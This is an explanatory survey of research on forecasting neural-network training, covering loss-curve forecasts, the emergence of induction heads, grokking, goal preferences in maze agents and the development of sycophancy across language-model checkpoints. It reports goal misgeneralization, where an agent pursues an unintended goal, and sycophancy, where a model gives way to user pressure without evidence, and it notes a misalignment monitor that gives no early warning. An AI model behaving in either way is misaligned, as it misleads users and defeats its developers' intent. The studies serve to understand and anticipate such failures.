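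Measurements from inside the learner may give earlier warnings than the usual logs. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training run with a deliberately introduced fault. The pattern of weight updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and gradient still looked healthy. A single run with an artificial fault doesn't show how often such a monitor would catch a natural failure or raise a false alarm.

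### Training a small forecaster

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model with 2 billion parameters to make forecasts, using 918 past runs. Training took little more than an hour on one GPU. The model learned to predict each later value as a ratio to the last observed one. In their tests, this worked far better than predicting the values themselves, probably because different runs have losses on very different scales.

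The small model had a skill of 0.69 on pretraining and 0.61 on fine-tuning, about level with Claude. These scores may be slightly too high. Zhao and colleagues removed runs from the same sweeps as the test runs, but a broader check found looser links between about half of the 918 runs and the test data. The model also had a skill of 0.72 on the 129 later runs, so those links are unlikely to explain its accuracy.

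On reinforcement learning runs, the small model was worse than the last-value forecast. Training it on more runs didn't fix this, and the skill of a larger version with 9 billion parameters fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as its training set grew from 918 to 8,727 runs. Almost all the added runs were pretraining runs. A later small model, trained for longer on data with many more reinforcement learning runs, had a skill of 0.22 on a separate set of reinforcement learning runs, where LC-PFN had −0.09.

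### Stopping weak runs early

Forecasts are useful for deciding which runs to finish. In a sweep of 16 runs, training each for 20% of its length and then finishing only one uses 25% of the compute needed to finish all 16, while finishing four uses 40%.

Zhao and colleagues simulated choosing which runs to finish in ten completed pretraining sweeps from two projects. They finished only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would do best. On average, its final loss was above the sweep's best by no more than 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs. To do as well by choosing on current loss, they had to finish a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other. Using GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions therefore took 33.5% and 42.6% less compute, respectively.

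These savings are uncertain because Zhao and colleagues calculated them after the fact from a handful of sweeps. In a test on 33 sweeps, which also included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they finished a quarter of the runs in each sweep, and no forecaster did significantly better than the last-value forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in one sweep, worse in two and equally well in the other 30. In many of these sweeps, the run that was ahead at 20% of training also finished first, so the last-value forecast already picked the best run.

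A more accurate forecaster can still pick worse runs. Suppose two runs will end with losses of 3.00 and 3.05. Forecasts of 3.20 and 3.25 are both off by 0.20 but rank the runs correctly, while forecasts of 3.04 and 3.02 are off by only 0.04 and 0.03 but rank them in the wrong order. In the project with six sweeps, Claude had higher skill than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.80 against 0.75), yet its top picks missed the best final loss by 19% of the gap on average.

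Researchers regularly decide which runs to stop, but Zhao and colleagues did not test human forecasters, so their results don't show whether language models are better than people at predicting how runs will turn out. The closest comparison is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), which asked forecasters which of two research ideas would work better. Its system was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing and clearly beat human experts. But the forecasters saw descriptions of the ideas and no training curves, and predicting which idea will work is a different skill from judging how a run will continue.

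### Research agents

AI agents that do research also produce progress curves. An agent repeatedly edits a solution, gets a score for it and keeps the best version, so its curve rises in steps separated by long flat stretches. Zhao and colleagues asked for forecasts after an agent had used 5% to 20% of its budget of time, money or attempts.

No forecaster beat the last-value forecast on single agent runs. Claude had a skill of −0.05 and GPT-5.6 Sol had −0.11. When an agent made no further progress, both models had still predicted a gain more than 80% of the time. The skill scores exclude these cases.

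Forecasters did better with groups of runs on the same task. From the first 20% of every run, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the group's median final score with a skill of about 0.33, though a simple statistical baseline did equally well. They were better at ranking tasks by how much agents would still improve, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between forecast and actual gains, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. Such rankings could help someone decide which tasks deserve more attempts, even though nobody could tell which attempt would succeed.

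### Same loss, different answers

Even a perfect forecast of loss or reward would predict only how well a model does, not what it has learned to do. Language models can do equally well in different ways, just as the mice did, whether they used one side of the screen or both.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, took a small language model saved at step 2,000 of its training, made a copy with a tiny change to its weights, and continued training both on the same data. After 200 more steps, the two had nearly the same loss, but their most likely next token differed 35.7% of the time. Both scored 56.0% on 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday physics, although they gave different answers to 28 of them. Each question has two options, so each model must have been right on 14 of those 28.

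Such differences barely show in the loss because it averages over many predictions. If a model considers two tokens almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities can reverse their order. One different token can then change the rest of the text. Fewer than 1% of the texts that the two copies generated were identical.

The effect depended strongly on timing. The same change made at step 4,000 altered none of the 200 answers. The effect was also much weaker in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, whose copies disagreed on only about 2% of next tokens. So for some learners, a forecast of the loss leaves much of the later policy unknown. It also doesn't show when the learner will acquire a particular ability, which can happen suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

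## Forecasting when a language model will acquire a specific ability

Early in training, a language model given "A B C A B" does not use the first "A B" to predict the next token. After a fairly short period of further training, it predicts C. Researchers call this ability to continue a repeated sequence *induction*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that induction appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the models that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

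Zhao and colleagues asked for forecasts of whole loss curves, in which the arrival of induction is at most a small bump. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when induction would arrive, separately for each training run.

### Two components that have to work together

Language models contain many *attention heads*, components that pick out earlier tokens and copy information from them. Induction needs two of these heads. The *previous-token head* records, at each token, which token came before it. The *induction head*, in a later layer, uses these records to find an earlier token that came right after a copy of the current token. In "A B C A B", the current token is the second B. The record at C shows that it followed B, so the induction head finds C and makes the model more likely to predict C next.

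An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because the second head needs the output of the first. When Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step into the architecture, the circuit could form within a single layer.

The need for several parts may also explain why the ability appears suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small models to label images from examples and manipulated their components during training. They identified three subcircuits that each developed smoothly but whose interaction may have caused the sudden change in performance. A forecaster who can measure such subcircuits may therefore be able to predict the ability before the model's behavior changes.

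### Predicting the timing from the training settings

A forecaster can also predict the timing before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this equation to 35 models:

steps until induction heads start to form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in each training step, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the equation predicts that induction heads start to form after about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23%, but the model reads 55% more tokens by that point because each step uses twice as many. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

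The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the equation's accuracy, because the number of tokens equals steps × B × C, so B and C are factors in both the predicted and observed numbers. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 80% of the models and predicted the number of steps for the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

The equation also doesn't cover cases where induction never appears. In artificial text based on real word-pair statistics, induction heads did not form when a repeated token had only a 10% chance of being followed by the same token as before.

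Runs with the same settings get the same forecast, although they differ by chance. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with three random seeds, which determine chance features of a run such as the model's starting weights. The standard deviation of the timing ranged from about 2% to 16% across configurations. Howe tried to predict this remaining variation.

### A signal from inside the model

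Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed. The models learned an artificial language in which each token influenced the next and some passages repeated at varying distances. Howe counted induction as acquired once a model predicted repeated random sequences better by 2 nats, or about 7 times the probability on the correct token. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

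The forecasting rule raised an alarm when a first-layer head's previous-token score, which measures how strongly the head attends to the previous token, reached 0.10. *Lead time* is the number of steps between the alarm and the event. Howe compared the previous-token score with a threshold on the training loss and with the slight, gradual improvement in copying that came before the sudden improvement.

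| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of the event | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early improvement in copying | −0.03 | – |

The loss ranked the runs just as well as the previous-token head, but mostly by detecting the change as it happened. In at least one run, its alarm came 25 steps after the event, even though Howe had chosen the best threshold in hindsight. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone, which would have missed this difference.

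Other monitors have the same weakness. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for harmful behavior that develops during fine-tuning. It gave false positives in only 2% of its checks on harmless models, but its median lead time was zero.

Early improvement in copying, the most obvious behavior to track, carried no information about when the ability would appear, so a forecaster had to look inside the models to rank these runs in advance.

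### Prediction intervals and blind tests

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated frequency, here 90%. Howe forecast that the event would come 975 steps after the alarm and measured the errors on 15 of the runs. With only 15 errors, the standard formula for 90% coverage bases the margin on the largest one. Howe applied this margin to the forecasts for the other 15 runs. The resulting intervals were about 300 steps wide, and all 15 contained the event.

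A forecaster who predicted step 6,500 for every run, without looking at any of them, would have been off by at most 900 steps. The alarm reduced the margin of error to about 150 steps, but it came only when a run was about 85% of the way to the event.

Howe then froze the rule, published it and tested it blind on new runs with different settings. In the first test, which used wider models and less repetitive text, the intervals contained the event in 10 of 10 runs. In the second, which used a new artificial language, they did so in 9 of 10. These are good results, but ten runs are too few to establish precisely how often the intervals are right. Intervals that were right only 75% of the time would still have a 6% chance of being right in all ten.

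### From a fixed delay to a proportional rule

The fixed delay of 975 steps worked because neither test changed the speed of learning much. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. Across 80 runs with various settings, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 84.3%. This gives the rule

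event time = 1.19 × signal time

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the signal time, which covers the whole range of ratios in those runs. The table applies both rules to two hypothetical runs, one at the original speed and one that learns more slowly.

| Signal appears at step | Fixed delay | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 6,475 (6,325 to 6,625) | 6,545 (6,105 to 7,480) |
| 12,000 | 12,975 (12,825 to 13,125) | 14,280 (13,320 to 16,320) |

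The two forecasts almost agree at the original speed, but for the slower run, the fixed-delay forecast falls before the proportional rule's interval begins.

Howe found the proportional rule after seeing the data, so it also needed a blind test. In that test, at a new learning rate, the rule's intervals contained the event in all 5 runs. The test was easy to pass because the intervals are very wide. The interval in the table's first row spans 1,375 steps, nearly as much as the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest events in the original 30 runs. The ratios in the blind test ranged from 1.160 to 1.226, which suggests that a much narrower interval could have worked. Nobody has yet explained why the signal appears about five sixths of the way to the event.

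### Models that can never acquire the ability

A rule that raises an alarm in every run would never miss an event, so a forecaster also needs to know how often the rule raises *false alarms*, which no event follows. Ordinary training runs provide little evidence on this, because almost any language model of reasonable size eventually acquires induction. Howe therefore built negative controls, models in which the ability could not form. Ten were trained on text without repetition, where induction would not help prediction, and five had only one layer.

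None of the 15 set off an alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but its score in those ten runs never exceeded 0.061. In that language, the current token was enough to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token helped only when passages repeated.

Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. Each token depended partly on the one before it, so a previous-token head was useful whether or not the model could learn induction. In this language, the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs. Testing it only on the first set of controls would have made it look reliable.

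The solution was to require both the previous-token head and the early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Each signal gave false alarms on its own, but the combination gave none in the 10 blocked runs. It also ranked all 10 runs that acquired induction in the right order, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. The early improvement in copying had been useless for timing in the first language, but here it helped rule out runs in which the previous-token head had formed for another reason.

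The combined signal raised no false alarms in Howe's 33 negative controls. If they were a random sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. More seriously, Howe may not have thought of every way a blocked model can look promising.

### Failures on grokking

Howe developed these methods in experiments on *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. In *Grokking*, for example, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all possible division problems in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. The network solved the training problems almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on the other half.

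This delay is very sensitive to training conditions. In another task, when 25% to 30% of the problems were available for training, reducing that share by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simplified setting in which the starting weights, the strength of the pattern, the amount of data and the penalty on large weights jointly determine whether and when grokking occurs.

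*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) notes that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalize or may never do so, and ordinary measurements don't show which. The paper proposes using a rise in a measure of the loss's curvature as a warning. Earlier work had observed this rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. The signal is useful only if it rarely appears in networks that never generalize.

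Howe tested forecasts on 466 runs of networks learning arithmetic or recognizing handwritten digits. Some forecasts worked well under familiar conditions. In the digit runs, a forecaster that combined several measurements predicted generalization a median of 10,400 steps in advance, or 60% of the delay between memorizing and generalizing.

Forecasts based on the overall size of a network's weights failed when Howe tested them on networks whose training had been deliberately altered. In ordinary runs, weight size was a good guide to when a network would generalize. Some of the alterations held the weights at a size where ordinary networks never generalize, but these networks generalized anyway. The median lead time of the forecasts fell to zero. The forecaster that combined measurements also lost its lead time, because the alterations disrupted the measurements that had helped it avoid false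 alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave a warning thousands of steps ahead, but it was prone to false alarms in other experiments.

On one set of arithmetic runs, no method gave useful forecasts while keeping false alarms to 5%. Some of these networks had learned the right structure but failed to generalize for another reason, and they showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before their breakthrough. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic also did not work on digits, or vice versa.

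The most impressive lead time, 34,200 steps, came from a measure that didn't require knowing the correct answers. But the measure raised false alarms on new blocked runs in a confirmation test Howe had specified in advance. It had mostly been detecting whether Howe had altered the training rather than whether the network was about to generalize.

Howe had more success with a rule based on what earlier experiments had shown about the causes of grokking. The rule required both evidence that the network had learned the right structure and a weight size at which generalization was possible. On the altered digit runs, the rule kept a median lead time of 12,400 steps. The combined signal for induction is similar because it also checks two conditions that must both hold.

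### Larger models and other abilities

In public language models, the previous-token head also forms before induction. Howe examined checkpoints (copies saved during training) of five Pythia models. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token head had a score of 0.37, but the models could hardly copy. At the next checkpoint examined, after about 2.1 billion tokens, all five had acquired induction. The models used the same batch and context size and changed at the same checkpoint, so Howe couldn't use them to test whether the signal predicts differences between runs.

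Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, interpolated between checkpoints to measure the timing in Pythia models more finely. In five of them, induction appeared at 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head formed, close to Howe's 1.19. The ratio was 1.244 in OLMo-1B, a model from a different family. Dong used the Pythia ratio to predict the timing in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%, while similar forecasts based on randomly chosen heads were off by 42.5%. Five of the six test models were versions of Pythia trained on data without duplicates, so the test covered only a narrow range of conditions.

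Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. For each of five sizes, they examined ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. The ability to continue a particular repeated sequence appeared at widely varying times, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. They also found that the task needed both a previous-token head and a copying head. Dong presents the accurate forecasts as a counterexample, but both findings can be true. Chance may determine when the previous-token head forms, while the time from then until induction may be fairly predictable. The runs that never acquired the ability would be useful for testing forecasts for false alarms, because no one designed those runs to fail.

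Induction appears so early in training that forecasting it has little practical use. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found that in three models with about a billion active parameters, the relevant heads formed within roughly the first 2% of training. Knowing when induction appears also helps little in predicting what happens afterward. Of the heads that were in the induction circuit when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times. The smallest Pythia model that Howe examined later partly lost the ability, and its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

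Forecasting a more consequential ability this way would require knowing which component forms first, and nobody knows this for most abilities. Howe could look for the previous-token head because researchers had already worked out how induction operates. Howe could also train dozens of small models on a single graphics card to calibrate the intervals and count false alarms. The developer of a very large model usually has only one training run, and no matching run in which the ability is known to be impossible.

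## Predicting which goals a trained agent will pursue

We can know when a learner will acquire an ability without knowing what it will use the ability for. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent still navigated competently, but it sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

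This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent does well in training but competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend in new situations. The training scores did not reveal the problem because, during training, heading for the corner was almost the same as heading for the cheese. Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from a description of its training in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

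### Training on one object, testing on two

Each of Brown and Young's agents saw a picture of an 8×8 maze containing a colored shape. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the shape and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The shape was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, and it was black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained 12 agents, one for each combination of shape and color, for 3 million steps each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained the copies for another 3 million steps on a second object, which was always red or black. This produced 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor, an object that earned no points.

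They then tested all 298 agents in mazes with two objects. In each of 100 attempts, they recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. A new color and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which makes 276 pairs.

Training without distractors doesn't specify which feature defines the goal. If the only object is a red cross, an agent can earn full reward by going to anything red, any cross or any object. Giving the agent a choice between a black cross and a red ring shows whether color or shape influences it more.

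The agents' preferences in these tests were coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that an agent picks one object over the other. They estimated an agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs, then predicted which object it would prefer in each remaining pair. Excluding near ties, 89.7% of these predictions were correct, so 24 scores, one per object, summarize most of an agent's 276 pairwise preferences.

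Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects. But one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents kept their preferences from the first stage even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred diamonds and blue objects.

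When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, but it gained little preference for the second goal's other feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It could already find red crosses by going to red things, so further training had little left to change. Psychologists call this effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

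### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young call their forecasting method *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. These numbers determine a value for each color and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its two features. With one object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

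p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))

Training then adjusts the ten numbers in small steps to increase

p + τ·[−p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)]

The term in square brackets is the *entropy*, which is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The slope of the whole expression is proportional to 1 − τ·v, so training has no further effect once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. With a target value of 2, the agent reaches its goal 88% of the time.

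If a stage of training lasts long enough to reach the target, its total effect is

w ← w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

Here w is the list of ten numbers, and φ is a list with a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The matrix S describes how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how much training on one feature also changes the values of others. The goal's current value is φ·Sw, so the numerator is how far that value falls short of the target.

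If all features are equally salient and training on one doesn't affect the others, the rule simplifies, and each of the goal's two features gains half the shortfall. The table makes both assumptions, with starting values of 0 and a target of 2.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
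| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

After training on the red cross, a black cross already has a value of 1 because it is a cross. The shortfall is 1, so when the second stage trains on the black cross, black and cross each gain 0.5. Red keeps its value of 1, although the second stage never rewards it. Cross ends at 1.5, higher than either goal alone would have produced, and black ends at 0.5, half its value after training on the black cross alone.

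These values lead to different choices when each agent is offered a red ring and a black ring. If it picks one of them, the agent trained on the red cross and then the black cross will pick the red ring 62% of the time, although its latest goal was black. Under the same condition, the agent trained only on the black cross will pick the red ring 27% of the time.

The real agents did not learn all features equally well, so Brown and Young estimated S from the agents' choices, along with τ and a starting value. All 298 agents share these 57 parameters. According to the estimates, when an agent trains on a black cross, 87% of the goal's gain in value comes from the cross and 13% from black. For a red diamond, 56% comes from red and 44% from the diamond. This fits the agents' behavior, since those trained on red crosses mostly went for crosses, while those trained on red diamonds mostly went for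 red.

### How well the method predicts choices

For each pair of objects, the method predicts how often an agent will reach the first object, the second or neither. Brown and Young score this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the three outcomes of

observed share · ln(observed share / predicted share)

A perfect forecast scores 0. The table gives average scores for agents whose choices the forecaster did not use to estimate the parameters.

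| Forecast | New agents | Two-stage agents, fitted on one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, fitted on agents without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, with no effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

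The middle column is the most impressive. One-stage agents don't directly show whether old goals persist or block new ones, so the forecast had to rely on the update rule for these effects. Its error was still about half the error from assuming that every goal was equally likely.

However, the tests are somewhat easier than they look. The two-stage agents began as copies of one-stage agents, so they may share accidental quirks with agents in the fitting data. Closely related training runs similarly made some forecasts of loss curves look too accurate. But the model has only 57 parameters for all the agents, so it has little capacity to memorize such quirks.

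Using only the last stage increased the error on new agents by about a third, but ignoring the order of the stages hardly changed it. One likely reason is that, in the simplified model, order matters only if the two goals share exactly one feature, which is true of 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors. If an agent trains on a red cross and a black ring, for example, all four features end up with a value of 1 in either order.

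Even when training order matters, ignoring it may cause only small errors. If the simplified model trained on the red cross and the black cross at once, red and black would each have a value of 0.67 and cross 1.33. These values are close enough for many forecasts, but they make a red ring and a black ring equally attractive, when the real order would determine which one the agent prefers. Brown and Young found clear order effects when goals shared a feature, and they suspect that their model doesn't fully capture them.

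### What watching the agent could add

The forecaster in these tests knows which goals an agent trained on but has seen none of its choices. Two agents with the same training history therefore get the same forecast, as did two people in the same role of a game in Erev and Roth's tests.

Observing the agent would probably help. Brown and Young predicted an agent's favorites in other pairs about 90% of the time using scores estimated from its own choices, and 79% of the time using its training history alone. A forecaster would probably gain less than this 11-point difference from early choices, because the 90% comes from watching the finished agent, and a second stage of training would change its preferences.

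Better estimates of the feature values would remove only part of the error. Latent policy gradients had an error of 0.151 when fitted to all the agents. Choosing the best feature values for each agent separately would lower it to 0.125, and giving every object its own score would lower it to 0.092. More than half of the gap between 0.151 and 0.092 therefore comes from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape.

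A forecaster could combine both kinds of information by testing an agent after its first stage, estimating its values from its choices, and simulating the second stage from those estimates. Brown and Young have the data for this because they tested the 12 one-stage agents that they copied. They report neither this forecast nor the last-value forecast, which predicts that the second stage will change nothing, so we can't calculate a skill score.

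The reward at the start of the second stage might also be informative. It often dropped when the goal changed, but some agents showed no drop because they already pursued a feature of the new goal.

How much any of this would help depends on how much chance affects an agent's goals. Brown and Young trained only one agent per history, so they can't separate chance from errors in their model. If agents with identical histories develop different preferences, researchers can tell them apart only by observing them. But an agent that always picks the same object reveals little about how it ranks the others.

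The method also needs tests outside this simple setting. All the agents used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, and their goals divided neatly into colors and shapes.

### Public forecasts about the cheese agent

People have also tried to predict an agent's goals from its training. Before the team studying the cheese agent published its results, team member Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a list of questions for readers to answer. He described the agent's network and training. He also disclosed that the agent was a case of goal misgeneralization, so readers knew that it would not always go to the cheese.

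Only a handful of people answered in public, and one of them had already talked with the team about its results. Most expected the agent to head for the top right and take the cheese only if it was near the agent or the corner. One suggested a cutoff of about five squares from the cheese. Another said they would be surprised if the agent got the cheese more than 30% of the time in "the other two quadrants", presumably the top left and bottom right. A third gave a 75% probability that, in very large mazes, the agent would find cheese in those areas less than a third of the time.

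The agent went for the cheese more often than these answers might suggest. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in a post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, report that it reached the cheese in 69% of the mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. But this average covers mazes with many sizes and cheese positions, so it doesn't show whether either numerical forecast was correct.

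A fixed cutoff did not predict whether the agent would go for the cheese. In one maze, the agent went to the corner even when it was only three squares from the cheese. In another, it took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but it would not take a two-square detour in a maze where the cheese was farther from the corner.

One reader estimated the probability that each factor on a list would make the agent more likely to take the cheese, with the other factors held constant. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner later examined the same factors in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). The fork is the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

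| Factor | Reader's probability | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese closer to the corner, in a straight line | 90% | Strong evidence for it |
| Cheese closer to the corner, in steps | 92% | Effect reversed once other distances were included |
| Cheese closer to the fork, in steps | 73% | Strong evidence for it |
| Cheese closer to the fork, in a straight line | 70% | Weak evidence for it |
| Fork closer to the corner, in a straight line | 35% | No reliable effect |

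The reader did well overall, and better than the team on the last factor. Turner and colleagues had expected the agent to take the cheese more often when the fork was close to the corner. Their first analysis showed the opposite, but Grietzer and Turner treated that result as a statistical artifact in a later analysis. The team correctly predicted that the straight-line distance between fork and cheese would matter in addition to the number of steps, although the evidence for this remains weak. If the agent were only trying to reach the cheese quickly, only the number of steps would matter.

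Watching the agent made more precise forecasts possible. Mini and colleagues used its choices in some mazes to predict its choices in others, based on three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese. Nobody asked the readers to predict the agent's choice in each of the same mazes, so the two kinds of forecast can't be compared directly.

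The training history alone gave some information, as it did for the agents that learned colors and shapes. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the cheese agent, each with the cheese placed in a corner area that ranged from one square to 15×15 squares. According to Mini and colleagues, the two versions with the smallest areas did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares. The other versions sometimes did, and all of them were more likely to take the cheese when it was closer to the corner.

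The readers' forecasts about the agent's goals are harder to score. Four of them gave a 60% to 70% chance that Turner and colleagues would find at least two parts of the policy, one that sought the cheese and one that sought the corner. Four readers also gave a chance of 10% or less that the agent had a single goal it planned for. Another reader, who had been studying a similar agent and may have answered after the results came out, gave 85% for the two parts but also 80% for a single goal. The team concluded that the agent had several goals, which depended on the situation, but seeking the cheese and seeking the corner did not explain everything it did. In some mazes it went to neither, and the team admits that it at first dismissed these cases as exceptions.

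The questions themselves are part of the difficulty. One asked for the probability that "we will conclude" that the policy had two such parts, which left the team to judge its own hypothesis. One reader answered "conclude what you want%" instead of giving a number.

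## When early checkpoints of a language model mislead

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which only continues text. The later steps, called *post-training*, turn it into an assistant. They usually start with fine-tuning on example answers. Developers often follow this with *preference optimization*, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favor the better one, and then with reinforcement learning. They save checkpoints along the way, and testing one is an obvious way to forecast the finished model's behavior.

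Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined how well a model's early behavior predicts its later *sycophancy*, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion or pressure without new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories, 504 of them from pretraining.

### Mapping where a model gives way

Each test uses one of 240 short stories, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The model has to call the act wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the first answer themselves and insert it as if the model had given it, so that every checkpoint starts from the same point. If the inserted answer is "wrong", the user may reply, "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was acceptable." The model then gives a second verdict, and Huang and Cai record the probabilities of "wrong"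 and "acceptable". They run every story with both inserted answers.

Models often drop the inserted answer without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the open model OLMo-3 7B did so 46% of the time after a neutral remark from the user. Huang and Cai therefore count only how much more often a model reverses under pressure than after a neutral remark. In the OLMo-3 7B base model, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal by 54 percentage points.

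An *item map* lists the effect for each story separately. If p is the probability that the model reverses the inserted answer, the effect is

ln(p/(1 − p)) under pressure − ln(p/(1 − p)) after the neutral remark

Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant were both built from Meta's Llama-3.1 8B base model, but they responded very differently to the peanut story. An opposing opinion raised p from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 (an effect of about 4.7) and from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant (about 0.4).

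A plain correlation between two maps can be misleading, because both checkpoints may simply be unsure about the same stories. Huang and Cai therefore first predict the finished model's map from a checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then add the checkpoint's own map and see how much the squared error shrinks:

score = 1 − (error with the map) / (error without the map)

This is a skill score whose baseline is the prediction without the map. Huang and Cai fit the prediction to the finished model's results on four fifths of the stories and test it on the rest. A forecaster partway through training would have none of those results, so the score measures how much information an early map contains, not how accurate a real forecast would have been.

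### A pattern that seemed to have settled

OLMo-3 7B became sycophantic before post-training. Its developers added text containing instructions in the second of three pretraining stages, and the average effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps. Post-training later changed the average by roughly 15 points or less. It fell in the Instruct version and rose in the Think version, which normally reasons before it answers. (Huang and Cai read its verdicts without letting it reason.)

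The maps were far less stable than the average. No pretraining checkpoint's map scored above 0.15 for predicting the map of either finished version. Scores for predicting the base model's map stayed at or below 0.15 through the second stage and rose mainly in the third, reaching 0.65 at step 9,000.

The pattern late in the second stage barely carried over into the third, though a forecaster could easily have concluded that it had settled. The map at step 40,000 predicted the map at step 45,000 with a score of 0.68, and the map at step 45,000 predicted the one at the end of the stage with a score of 0.90. Correlations between neighboring maps in this period, taking the unpressured answers into account, ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. But the map at the end of the stage predicted the first checkpoint of the third stage with a score of only 0.09.

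Maps lasted much longer in post-training than in pretraining. The typical score from one checkpoint to the next was between 0.65 and 0.99 during post-training of the OLMo and Tülu-3 models, but between 0.01 and 0.13 during pretraining of the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because neighboring pretraining checkpoints are often separated by much more training.

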